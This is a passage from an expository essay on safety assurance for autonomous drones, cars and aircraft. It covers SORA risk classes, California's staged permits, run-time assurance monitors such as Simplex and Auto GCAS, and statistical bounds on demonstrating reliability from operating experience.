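Restrictions are valuable because the safety target is fixed. Suppose a drone may cause no more than one fatal accident per million flight hours. If one loss of control in ten would kill somebody, the drone may lose control only once in 100,000 hours. Over emptier land, where one loss of control in a thousand would kill somebody, it may lose control once in 1,000 hours and still meet the target. The operator then has much less to prove, even though the drone is no better and no easier to test.

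For example, a delivery drone might measure 2.5 metres across, have a top speed of 30 metres per second, and be heavy enough to break through a roof. Its operator works through ten steps.

1. The operator describes the operation and draws its boundaries. The drone normally stays inside the "flight geography". Around that lies a contingency volume, where the crew must bring the drone back, and then a buffer on the ground, where the drone should come down if it leaves the contingency volume.
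2. The operator looks up the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density anywhere inside these boundaries. One busy village therefore sets the class for the whole route.
3. Mitigations such as a parachute can lower the class. In this example the operator claims none.
4. The operator finds the air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how often the drone would meet manned aircraft.
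5. Limits on the hours or boundaries of flight can lower the air risk class. Here it is b.
6. The operator shows that the drone can detect and avoid other aircraft, to a standard that rises with the remaining air risk. In class a there is no such requirement.
7. The ground and air classes together give the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, from I to VI.
8. The operator works out how strong the containment must be, meaning the measures that keep the drone within its boundaries.
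9. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives, on matters such as design, maintenance, crew training and weather limits.
10. The operator assembles the evidence into a portfolio for the authority.

The results below come from the JARUS tables and assume that the land surrounding the operation averages 1,000 people per square kilometre, with no outdoor crowd of 40,000 or more within a kilometre.

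| Busiest ground under the drone | People per km² | Ground risk class | SAIL | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest or large farms | under 5 | 3 | II | Medium |
| Small farms | under 50 | 4 | III | Low |
| Homes on large plots | under 500 | 5 | IV | Low |
| Suburb | under 5,000 | 6 | V | Low |
| City centre | under 50,000 | 7 | VI | Low |

Moving the flight from a suburb to a forest lowers it from SAIL V to SAIL II, which greatly reduces the evidence the operator must provide. At SAIL V, the operator must meet 14 of the 17 objectives at the high level and three at the medium level. At SAIL II, one objective is at the medium level and ten are at the low level, and the operator does not have to show compliance with the other six. As a rule, "low" means the operator declares that the drone meets the objective, "medium" means the operator supplies test or operating data, and "high" means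 a competent third party has checked the claim.

In return, the operator may have to meet a stricter containment requirement, shown in the last column. JARUS assumes that a drone out of control may fly in any direction, so the operator must consider everyone within three minutes' flight at top speed, which is 5.4 kilometres here. For the forest flight, the operator has offered little evidence that the drone will stay under control, so must offer better evidence that it cannot reach the town. If the surrounding land averaged 10,000 people per square kilometre, the forest flight would need high containment, while the suburban flight would still need only low containment.

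This exchange is the best argument for restriction. An operator can show that a drone will stay inside a set boundary with evidence about its position and some means of ending the flight, whereas showing that it flies well in every condition requires evidence about all of its behaviour. Engineers can test the first, much narrower claim even if the rest of the software is a neural network. The ground risk class does not depend on who or what flies the drone, and JARUS intends the method for every level of automation, although it points operators to further guidance on novel or complex designs at SAIL II.

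The tables also show that a restriction lowers the evidence required only if it reduces the dominant risk. In air risk class d, the highest, an operation is SAIL VI even over ground that the operator has closed to the public, because emptying the ground does not reduce the risk of a collision with an airliner. Conversely, moving the flight over the suburb from class c airspace to class a leaves it at SAIL V.

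### California's staged permits

For cars, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in stages, approving named areas and conditions rather than using a comparable table. A company first tests with a safety driver on board, then without one, and only then may apply to deploy its vehicles on public roads.

On 28 April 2026 California's DMV approved rules that set a minimum mileage for each testing phase. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that a company must complete 50,000 miles per phase with light vehicles and 500,000 with heavy ones, and must submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations. The rules also lift the state's ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more and let emergency officials order vehicles out of an area. Some provisions took effect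 immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others.

The tenfold difference follows the same reasoning as SORA's size columns, since a heavy lorry does more damage when it fails and so needs more evidence. But the distances are modest. Fifty cars averaging 20 miles per hour for ten hours a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in five days. Driving that far can reveal that a system is plainly not ready, but it provides little evidence that a system is safe. The argument for safety therefore depends mostly on the safety case and the limits in the permit.

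California's approach is more flexible than SORA's because officials can consider a particular neighbourhood or kind of weather. It is also harder to predict, because a robotaxi company has to persuade an official, whereas a drone operator using SORA can look up in advance what a move from farmland to suburb will require.

### Pressure to expand

Critics of restriction doubt that the limits will last. A robotaxi company earns more with every district it adds, and its competitors are adding districts too. Each extension looks small next to the area already approved, and anyone who wants to refuse it has to argue that a harm that has not happened matters more than the added revenue. After twenty extensions, the company may be operating across a whole region on evidence from a few streets.

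Operators can also redraw the boundary itself. JARUS tells authorities to watch for applicants who include land in the operational volume that they never intend to use, purely to change which areas count as adjacent. An applicant might do this to push the surrounding zone out into open country, which would lower its average population and therefore the containment requirement, even though the drone would fly where it always had. The rules can loosen as well. EASA (2025) listed lower evidence requirements for most SAIL II flights within the pilot's sight among the benefits of version 2.5. EASA presents this as a simplification that keeps safety high, and it may well be one, but an operator's obligations can shrink without any change in the drone.

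Defenders reply that the approach is meant to allow expansion. The maker starts small, learns, and widens the limits as the evidence grows. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a form of this that they call bootstrapping, in which safe operation on a small scale helps to justify operation on a larger one. Expansion undermines the restriction only when the evidence does not keep up, and a regulator can guard against that by setting the requirements for each step in advance. Under SORA, an operator who moves from forest to suburb must meet the 14 high-level objectives, however strong the commercial case for the move.

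Under a JARUS rule that other regulators could copy, operators in the "specific" category cannot automatically take credit for the safety record built up by large numbers of drones in the "open" category, because the new operations carry additional risks. Applied to cars, the rule would mean that a million safe miles on dry streets do not automatically count towards a permit to drive in snow. Expanding a system's operations step by step on the basis of past experience is reasonable only under a rule like this, because experience supports the next step only to the extent that it resembles the last.

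These replies work best when somebody other than the maker sets the limits. A maker that writes its own operational design domain (ODD) can rewrite it, and its engineers then face the pressure to do so. The outside body must also tighten limits after bad news as readily as it widens them after good news. The 2026 restrictions on Waymo's robotaxis are the fullest test of this so far, with mixed results.

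### Confinement and usefulness

The other main objection is that restrictions may make a system safe by making it useless. The shuttle on its isolated track is easy to trust, but it does little that a small train could not. Limits also compound. If a robotaxi may operate in 90% of hours and 90% of weather, and can reach 80% of the destinations people want, it can serve about 65% of trips, assuming these limits are independent. The share would probably be lower in practice, because people want taxis most when it rains.

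The problem is worse for weapons because an opponent can exploit any published or guessable limit. For example, if a system may not fire when smoke obscures its cameras, the opponent can make smoke to prevent it from firing.

The objection has little force for many jobs. A drone that inspects pipelines or surveys crops has no reason to fly over a city, so a limit that keeps it away from cities does not hinder its work. JARUS has already completed risk assessments for operators who accept preset limits, which saves them most of the analysis. According to Unmanned Airspace's *JARUS updates predefined risk assessments and BASIC operations manual*, one of these assessments covers drones up to 3 metres across and under 25 kilograms, flying beyond the pilot's sight at up to 35 metres per second over areas below a maximum population density.

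Limits on a taxi service need not apply all the time. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "reduced operating domain", an extra set of limits that takes effect only in certain circumstances, so the company can use the full domain the rest of the time. If a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors, it slows to a speed at which its short-range sensors are enough and takes its passengers to a safe place. A car that encounters emergency roadworks might lower its top speed, limit automation to lane-keeping and leave the rest to the driver, or do both.

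Bloomfield and Rushby take this further with "micro-ODDs", a term they adopt from earlier work. Engineers divide the whole domain into slices in advance and pair each slice with a backup guard assured for its conditions. The car that stops from 10 metres per second in 15 metres on a dry road needs 55 metres on ice, if it can brake there at only 1 metre per second squared. A single guard for a domain that includes ice would have to require 55 clear metres even on dry roads, which would make the car impractical in traffic. With separate slices for dry and icy roads, the required distance is 15 metres on most days and 55 only when the road is icy.

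The maker has to assure less in each slice, because each guard relies on a short list of assumptions. But the system also has to detect which slice it is in, and Bloomfield and Rushby require that detector to be assured. If it reports a dry road when there is ice, the car stops 40 metres too late. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the icy guard the default, so that the car may close the gap only once the detector has established that the road is dry. When the detector is unsure, the car loses some time but keeps a safe distance. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the ODD they compute from recorded data could also serve as a monitor that warns early when the system approaches its limits.

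The number of slices also grows quickly, since ten conditions with two states each make 1,024 combinations. Many of these could share a guard, but someone has to show which ones. Hawkins and colleagues also require a separate argument that the system stays sufficiently safe outside its defined context, whether a person has taken control or the system has left that context by accident. A position fix is usually enough to detect that a drone has crossed a line on a map, but ice, glare and thin fog have no such line. How much of this approach carries over from drones to cars depends on how hard those conditions are to detect.

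## The case for guarding an unverified system with a verified monitor

A scope restriction that bans driverless cars on icy days also keeps them off streets that stay dry, because nobody can predict in the morning where ice will form. Run-time assurance limits the car's behaviour rather than its deployment. A verified monitor compares the car's situation with a safety limit many times a second, so the car may travel freely at one moment and brake hard two seconds later on the same street.

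With a verified monitor, the safety argument no longer depends on how the main software works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that verifying the monitor gets no harder as the main software grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when that software changes. A company that retrains its driving network every month would have to gather new evidence each time under learning assurance, but could keep the same monitor and proof under run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues add that the approach should increase confidence in a system, but that makers still need some confidence in the main software.

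### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby place this design on one side of a wider disagreement. On what they call the dependability view, engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and nobody understands a neural network that well. Engineers should therefore trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they can assure by ordinary methods. On the trustworthiness view, engineers should assure the network itself, which is the aim of EASA's learning assurance and the ACAS Xu proofs.

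Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, contrast "safe use of AI" with "safe AI". They start from a principle older than AI, that the engineers of a critical system must know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires, and cannot rely on tests alone. Engineers can know this about traditional software but not about a neural network, so they should treat the network as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy typically provide "little credible assurance".

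That judgment is too harsh for small networks like those of ACAS Xu, but fair for networks that interpret camera images, because there is no specification to verify them against.

The design is older than the current generation of networks. In 1998 Seto and colleagues proposed the "Simplex architecture" as a way to upgrade control software safely while it was running, with a reliable old controller ready to take over if the new one malfunctioned. Lui Sha, a member of the group, described the principle in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity.

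### The parts of the architecture

Aviation has a written standard for this design, ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*. ASTM wrote the second edition (2021) with unmanned aircraft in mind. The architecture has five parts, which are easiest to follow in an example such as a cargo drone with a neural-network autopilot.

The autopilot is the "complex function", the part that lacks the usual evidence. A cheap commercial component with no design records could fill the same role. The autopilot sends its commands to a switch, which passes commands to the motors from only one source at a time.

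An input manager collects the sensor readings and checks them before the other safety components use them. One of its checks compares independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft can move. If the satellite receiver shows a climb of 200 metres in one second, and the drone can climb only 5, the input manager rejects the reading.

The safety monitor uses the checked data to work out whether the drone has left its safe limits or is about to. It may also examine the autopilot's commands, but it can work from the drone's movements alone. When it detects a problem, it sets the switch to the recovery function, which gives simpler commands, such as to return to level flight, land or open a parachute.

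Everything except the autopilot has to meet conventional standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write the standard's second edition, say in *ASTM F3269* that the safety components need the same assurance level that the autopilot would have needed. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A. The level A work therefore remains, but it moves from a network, for which no agreed method exists, to a few conventional programs that DO-178C can handle.

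Coverage under F3269 means that the designer has, at every point where the complex function may operate, a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer must develop it or bar operation there. Suppose the drone's monitor uses a terrain map to avoid the ground, but the map omits power lines. The designer must then add a way to detect the lines or keep the drone away from them. A maker that relies on a monitor therefore still needs scope restrictions wherever the monitor or recovery function has a gap.

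Restrictions can also depend on monitors. In a feasibility study called ALAADy, the German Aerospace Center used the architecture to confine a cargo aircraft to a set area. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, the monitor ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. SORA requires this kind of containment when an operator offers little evidence about the rest of the aircraft.

### When the monitor must act

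A monitor has to intervene before harm becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states in which no harm has happened yet from the smaller set of states in which the system can still avoid harm. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor has to keep the car inside the smaller set.

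For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the boundary of that set is the stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the braking deceleration. At 10 metres per second, the car in the earlier braking example needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres to stop, so the monitor must act at least that far before the obstacle.

The trigger point moves if the delay or the road changes. The last column below gives the speed at which the car would hit the obstacle if the monitor still acted at 15 metres.

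| Situation | Delay | Braking | Monitor must act at | Impact speed if it acts at 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 15 m | No impact |
| Dry road, longer delay | 1.0 s | 5 m/s² | 20 m | 7.1 m/s |
| Wet road | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 21.7 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Wet road, longer delay | 1.0 s | 3 m/s² | 26.7 m | 8.4 m/s |

An extra half second of delay, perhaps from a slow computer, turns a safe stop into a collision at 70% of the original speed. The first edition of F3269 therefore required designers to add up the delays in the sensors and input manager, the monitor and switch, and the recovery function. It called the point that must never be crossed a "hard limit" and the earlier trigger point a "soft limit". The interval between sensor readings also adds delay. A car moving at 10 metres per second can travel 5 metres between scans if its sensor scans the road twice a second.

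A designer could make the car safer by having the monitor trigger at 30 metres in all conditions, but the car would then brake for many obstacles that the main software was about to avoid. ASTM's first edition warned that such false triggers undermine users' confidence and make operations less efficient. It also treated repeated use of the fallback during one mission as a sign that the complex function was not working properly.

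### Switching and filtering

In the Simplex design, the main software has full control until the monitor triggers, and then the fallback takes over completely. A filter instead changes each command as little as possible while keeping the system safe.

The same car can illustrate the difference. If we ignore the delay, it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and any distance beyond that is spare. A typical filter limits how fast the spare distance may shrink. In this example, the limit in metres per second equals the spare distance in metres, so when the car has 5 metres to spare, that distance may shrink at no more than 5 metres per second.

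| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance | Highest acceleration the filter allows | What a switch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | Leaves the command alone |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 (no speeding up) | Leaves the command alone |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² (gentle braking) | Leaves the command alone |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) | Brakes fully |

Each row assumes the car is still travelling at 10 metres per second. In practice the filter would have slowed it earlier, and the car might never need full braking.

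Passengers would prefer the filter because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, a switch can feel abrupt. They add that it can wear out the machinery, especially if control flips rapidly back and forth near the limit. Designers can prevent the flipping by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, such as a clear path ahead. But a filter needs more computation and a more detailed mathematical model of the vehicle. A switch can rely on one simple, predictable manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, which helps explain why the best-known system in service uses a switch.

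### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such crashes, in which the aircraft is working normally, account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may be distracted or disoriented, or may lose consciousness in a tight turn.

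The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a standard recovery now, rolling its wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path would touch the buffered terrain, the system performs the recovery and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

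The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out how late the system could act, a 1995 study had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers chose a window of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could recover, which is about 300 metres of flight at 400 knots.

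The same priorities leave gaps in the protection. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow, its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or a supporting subsystem has failed. The last exclusion exists because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the developers, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions. That percentage is a developer's estimate, and counts of saves leave out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. Still, an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died, so even a dozen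 saves are strong evidence that the design prevents crashes into terrain.

Other forces are adopting Auto GCAS. The US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, and Lockheed Martin will supply it for Israel's F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026). Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation after a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. The new flight-control software arrived for testing in July, according to Liberty Times's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中* (2026). A monitor can be independent of whoever is flying, but engineers still have to adapt and test it for each type of aircraft.

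All these saves involved human pilots, so they are only partial evidence for aircraft flown by AI. The calculation is the same whoever is flying, but a faulty network might make different mistakes. For example, it could often fly too slowly for the recovery to work, which a trained pilot rarely does. The designer would then need another monitor to keep the aircraft from flying that slowly.

### A neural network on the runway

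*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a 2020 test in which Collins Aerospace applied the architecture to a neural network that steered an aircraft on the ground. The network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centreline of the runway or taxiway. Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional means. One used satellite positioning, another detected the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the third added up accelerations measured by onboard sensors.

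A selector chose whichever monitor had the highest confidence at that moment. Another program predicted where the aircraft would come to rest if it stopped, then ordered normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft did not have to stop on the runway every time the network made an error. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

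The engineers then deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images for one version, which they ran at four in the afternoon, and only afternoon images for another, which they ran at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. According to the project page of Assured Autonomy, the US defence research programme behind the work, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Cofer gives no rate of failures or unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work, but not how reliably.

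Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tried to make the neural network in Boeing's experimental taxiing system more trustworthy. They searched in simulation for runway conditions that made the aircraft stray from the centreline, traced the causes, and retrained the network. Retraining removed several of the failures, but a search of this kind cannot show that none remain. The Collins monitors did not need a list of the network's failures, because they measured the aircraft's position directly.

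Cofer points out that this approach may not extend to other tasks, because engineers may not always be able to build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network. They can on a runway because the centreline has a known position, but it is harder on a road full of other people.

### Letting the monitor use the AI's output

*Perception Simplex*, an earlier design for cars, avoids most of the difficulty by checking only whether something solid is ahead. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional program that groups the returning points into objects. Its designers worked out that the program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings.

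This rule leads to a speed limit. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, the program would detect any obstacle at least 30 centimetres tall from 20 metres away. With the earlier delay and dry-road braking, a car could stop within that distance from speeds of up to 11.9 metres per second.

This design brakes too often because the lidar program cannot determine which lane an object is in. It may stop the car for a vehicle parked safely to one side. The main network detects lanes, but safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified information.

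*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this rule by letting the monitor use an output of the AI if that output neither feeds into the function the monitor guards nor depends on it. Lane detection qualifies because obstacle detection does not use its results. An earlier processing step that feeds obstacle detection does not qualify, because one fault there could mislead both the AI and the monitor. Bansal and colleagues prove that under this condition the car remains safe when only obstacle detection fails.

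If lane detection fails along with obstacle detection, the new design is riskier than the old one. Suppose a lane error leads to an unsafe action half the time, a missed obstacle does so 80% of the time, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. When both detectors fail, the formulas give a 90% chance of an unsafe action for the AI alone, 50% with the old monitor and 70% with the new one. Neither guarantee covers this case, and the new design's added risk is a tradeoff for braking less often.

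The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator, running each system ten times in each scenario. They made the AI miss a stationary obstacle on every run.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs that finished the route |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

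The new monitor prevented every collision, and it stopped the car much less often for harmless objects because it eased off the accelerator instead of braking when an object was in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither guarded car finished the route, because each run ended with the emergency stop. In a different simulator, the researchers let the monitor send the obstacle's position to the planning software so that the car could change lanes in time. The car finished 29 of 39 runs.

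These results are good, but the conditions were very easy. The simulations had clear weather and no other traffic. The proof assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the tests also assumed correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds if an obstacle is moving away, as on a freeway with separated traffic, but call objects that cross the car's path an open problem.

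Their test of independence is also weak because it checks only whether one function feeds another, so two functions can pass it and still share the same inputs. In the experiment, a single network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun or an unfamiliar scene could therefore cause errors in both at once, and the proof does not cover that case.

### Sensing, fallbacks and shared failures

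A guarantee from run-time assurance holds only if the monitor senses the hazard correctly, a safe fallback is always available, and the monitor does not fail together with the software it guards. Auto GCAS meets these conditions unusually well. The ground does not move, a map records its height, and conventional instruments measure the aircraft's position and speed. Pulling up nearly always helps, and a pilot's loss of consciousness does not affect the terrain map.

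A child on the pavement is much harder to guard against. At 10 metres per second, the car in the stopping example needs 2.5 seconds to stop, including the delay, and a child running at 3 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time. A monitor that could not identify who was likely to run would have to slow the car for anyone within 7.5 metres of its path, which on many city streets means everyone on both pavements. To let the car keep moving, the monitor has to distinguish a child chasing a ball from an adult waiting for a bus, and only a learned component can do that reasonably well.

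Bloomfield and Rushby draw on the case of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck and killed in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a dark road. US investigators found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would enter the car's path, and it did not treat a collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. A monitor that reacted only to objects already in the car's lane would probably also have acted too late, because she was in other lanes for most of the 5.6 seconds.

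Fallbacks can fail too. A car can usually stop, although stopping in fast traffic creates a new danger. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest fallbacks such as repeatedly flying a safe circle. Two monitors can also issue conflicting commands, such as a descent to avoid another aircraft and a climb to avoid a hill. The Auto GCAS developers dealt with this by combining ground and air collision avoidance in a single system. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on how to choose between several monitors and fallbacks.

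The easiest weakness to underestimate is that the AI and the monitor can fail for the same reason. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error in one encounter in 10,000, and the monitor misses one hazard in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in ten million encounters. But if glare causes many of the AI's errors and also affects the monitor's camera, the monitor might miss one in ten of the hazards the AI misses. Both then fail together once in 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as often, even though each component's overall failure rate is unchanged.

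Defenders of run-time assurance accept much of this. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish systems whose guards engineers can fully assure, such as a drone inside a geofence, from systems like self-driving cars, whose guards cannot reach that standard because they need AI to perceive the road. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of protection, so that no single failure causes an accident, and guards that differ as much as possible from the main software. A guard might use lidar where the main software relies on cameras, or a network with a different design and training data. Separate monitors could also detect when the car has left its operational design domain (ODD). They also recommend "micro-ODDs" that limit what each guard has to handle.

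This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up part of the original advantage. A guard that contains a network can still prevent many accidents, and its task is easier than driving if it only has to recognise people near the road. But its maker must show how often the network fails, and how often it fails in the same situations as the main software. A conventional proof cannot establish either figure, so the maker has to measure both, and joint failures may be so rare that measuring them takes an enormous amount of driving.

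## How much operating experience is enough, and whether a smaller envelope reduces it

The rarer a failure is, the longer a system has to run before anyone can show that it is rare. This makes joint failures of an AI and its monitor hard to measure, and it limits any safety claim based on operating experience, whether the maker relies on verification, restriction or a monitor.

### The 3/n bound

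Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and its failures are independent. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it has run that long without failing, a high λ becomes implausible. Setting the probability at 5% gives the usual cut-off:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 333 hours. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. The bound does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

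The best-known target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the formula, showing this takes about three billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying without a break would need 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

The target is not unreasonable. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

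Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing 10,000 copies of the software at once would still take over a century to produce one expected failure. They also considered extrapolating from the improvement in reliability as bugs are fixed. In one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

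Their remaining hope was redundancy, in which several separately written programs vote on each output. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But the programs might share a weakness that makes two of them fail together once in ten million hours, which is over 300 times as often. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure in either case, so it could not show which system the maker had. A maker who multiplies an AI's failure rate by its monitor's has the same problem, because the calculation assumes that the two fail independently.

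Aviation regulators chose to require disciplined development instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, critically summarise this position as accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody can prove that the software meets the target. EASA's learning assurance is open to the same criticism, because good development practice does not establish the rate of catastrophic failure.

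Cars have an easier target. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as US drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Many people concluded from these figures that test driving alone could not establish safety before deployment. Even completing California's minimum of 50,000 test miles without a crash could not rule out a rate of one crash every 17,000 miles.

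### The same target in a smaller envelope

The formula does not depend on the size of the envelope. A robotaxi that stays in one suburb needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show a rate below one per 100 million miles, just like a robotaxi that may drive anywhere in the country. A restriction can still help by making the test miles more representative of service or by relaxing the target.

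Suppose a maker drives 300 million miles on dry roads without a fatal crash, then starts a service that does 1% of its driving in snow. If the cars have a fatal crash every 100,000 miles in snow, this adds one per ten million miles to the overall rate, ten times the maker's supposed bound of one per 100 million. Banning the cars from snow makes the old miles a fair sample of the new service. The maker still needs the 300 million dry miles, but it no longer needs another 300 million in snow, which would take 30 billion miles of ordinary service to collect.

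A restriction that reduces the harm from each failure also raises the failure rate that can be allowed. The drone in the earlier SORA example is allowed to lose control once in 100,000 hours over busy ground, but once in 1,000 hours over emptier land. Demonstrating these rates takes 300,000 and 3,000 failure-free hours. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would need just over ten years for the busier ground and 38 days for the emptier land. However, the operator now has to justify the estimate of how rarely a crash there would kill somebody, which depends on where people are rather than on how well the drone flies.

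A restriction can also limit how much people are exposed while there is little evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. The same formula applies to miles. After ten million miles without failure, the chance of completing the next million without one is 91%, but the chance for the next ten million is only 50%. A company that doubles its total mileage at every stage therefore accepts a 50% chance of a failure each time, unless it has other evidence. One that adds a tenth accepts a chance of one in eleven. This is a reason to expand slowly when bootstrapping.

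### New cities, roads and software releases

Operating evidence applies to one version of a system in the conditions where it has operated. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability can differ greatly between users, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Conditions change when a self-driving car moves to a new city with different junctions and driving habits, or onto a freeway with higher speeds and merging traffic.

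A software release changes the system. Most releases probably make a car safer, but a faulty repair can introduce a new danger of any size. According to Littlewood and Strigini, operation alone can give confidence in a repair only if the software runs for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

Taken strictly, this would reset the mileage count to zero with every release. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of non-freeway city driving, or one per 45 million miles. If a fleet drove 15 million miles on each release without a fatal crash, the evidence from one release could not rule out a rate of one per five million miles, nine times the human rate. A company that updates its software regularly could therefore never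 show that it had matched the human rate of fatal crashes.

That is too strict, because success in one place is some evidence about the next. If a method has succeeded in all n of its trials and we began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports lower injury rates than human drivers in all five areas for which it publishes results. If we treat each area as a trial, the chance of success in a sixth is 6/7, or 86%. That is encouraging, but too low to approve a sixth area on the record alone. It also assumes that the sixth resembles the others, none of which gets much snow. New conditions can also arise in a familiar area, such as the construction zones that caused trouble for Waymo's cars in 2026.

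### Conservative Bayesian inference

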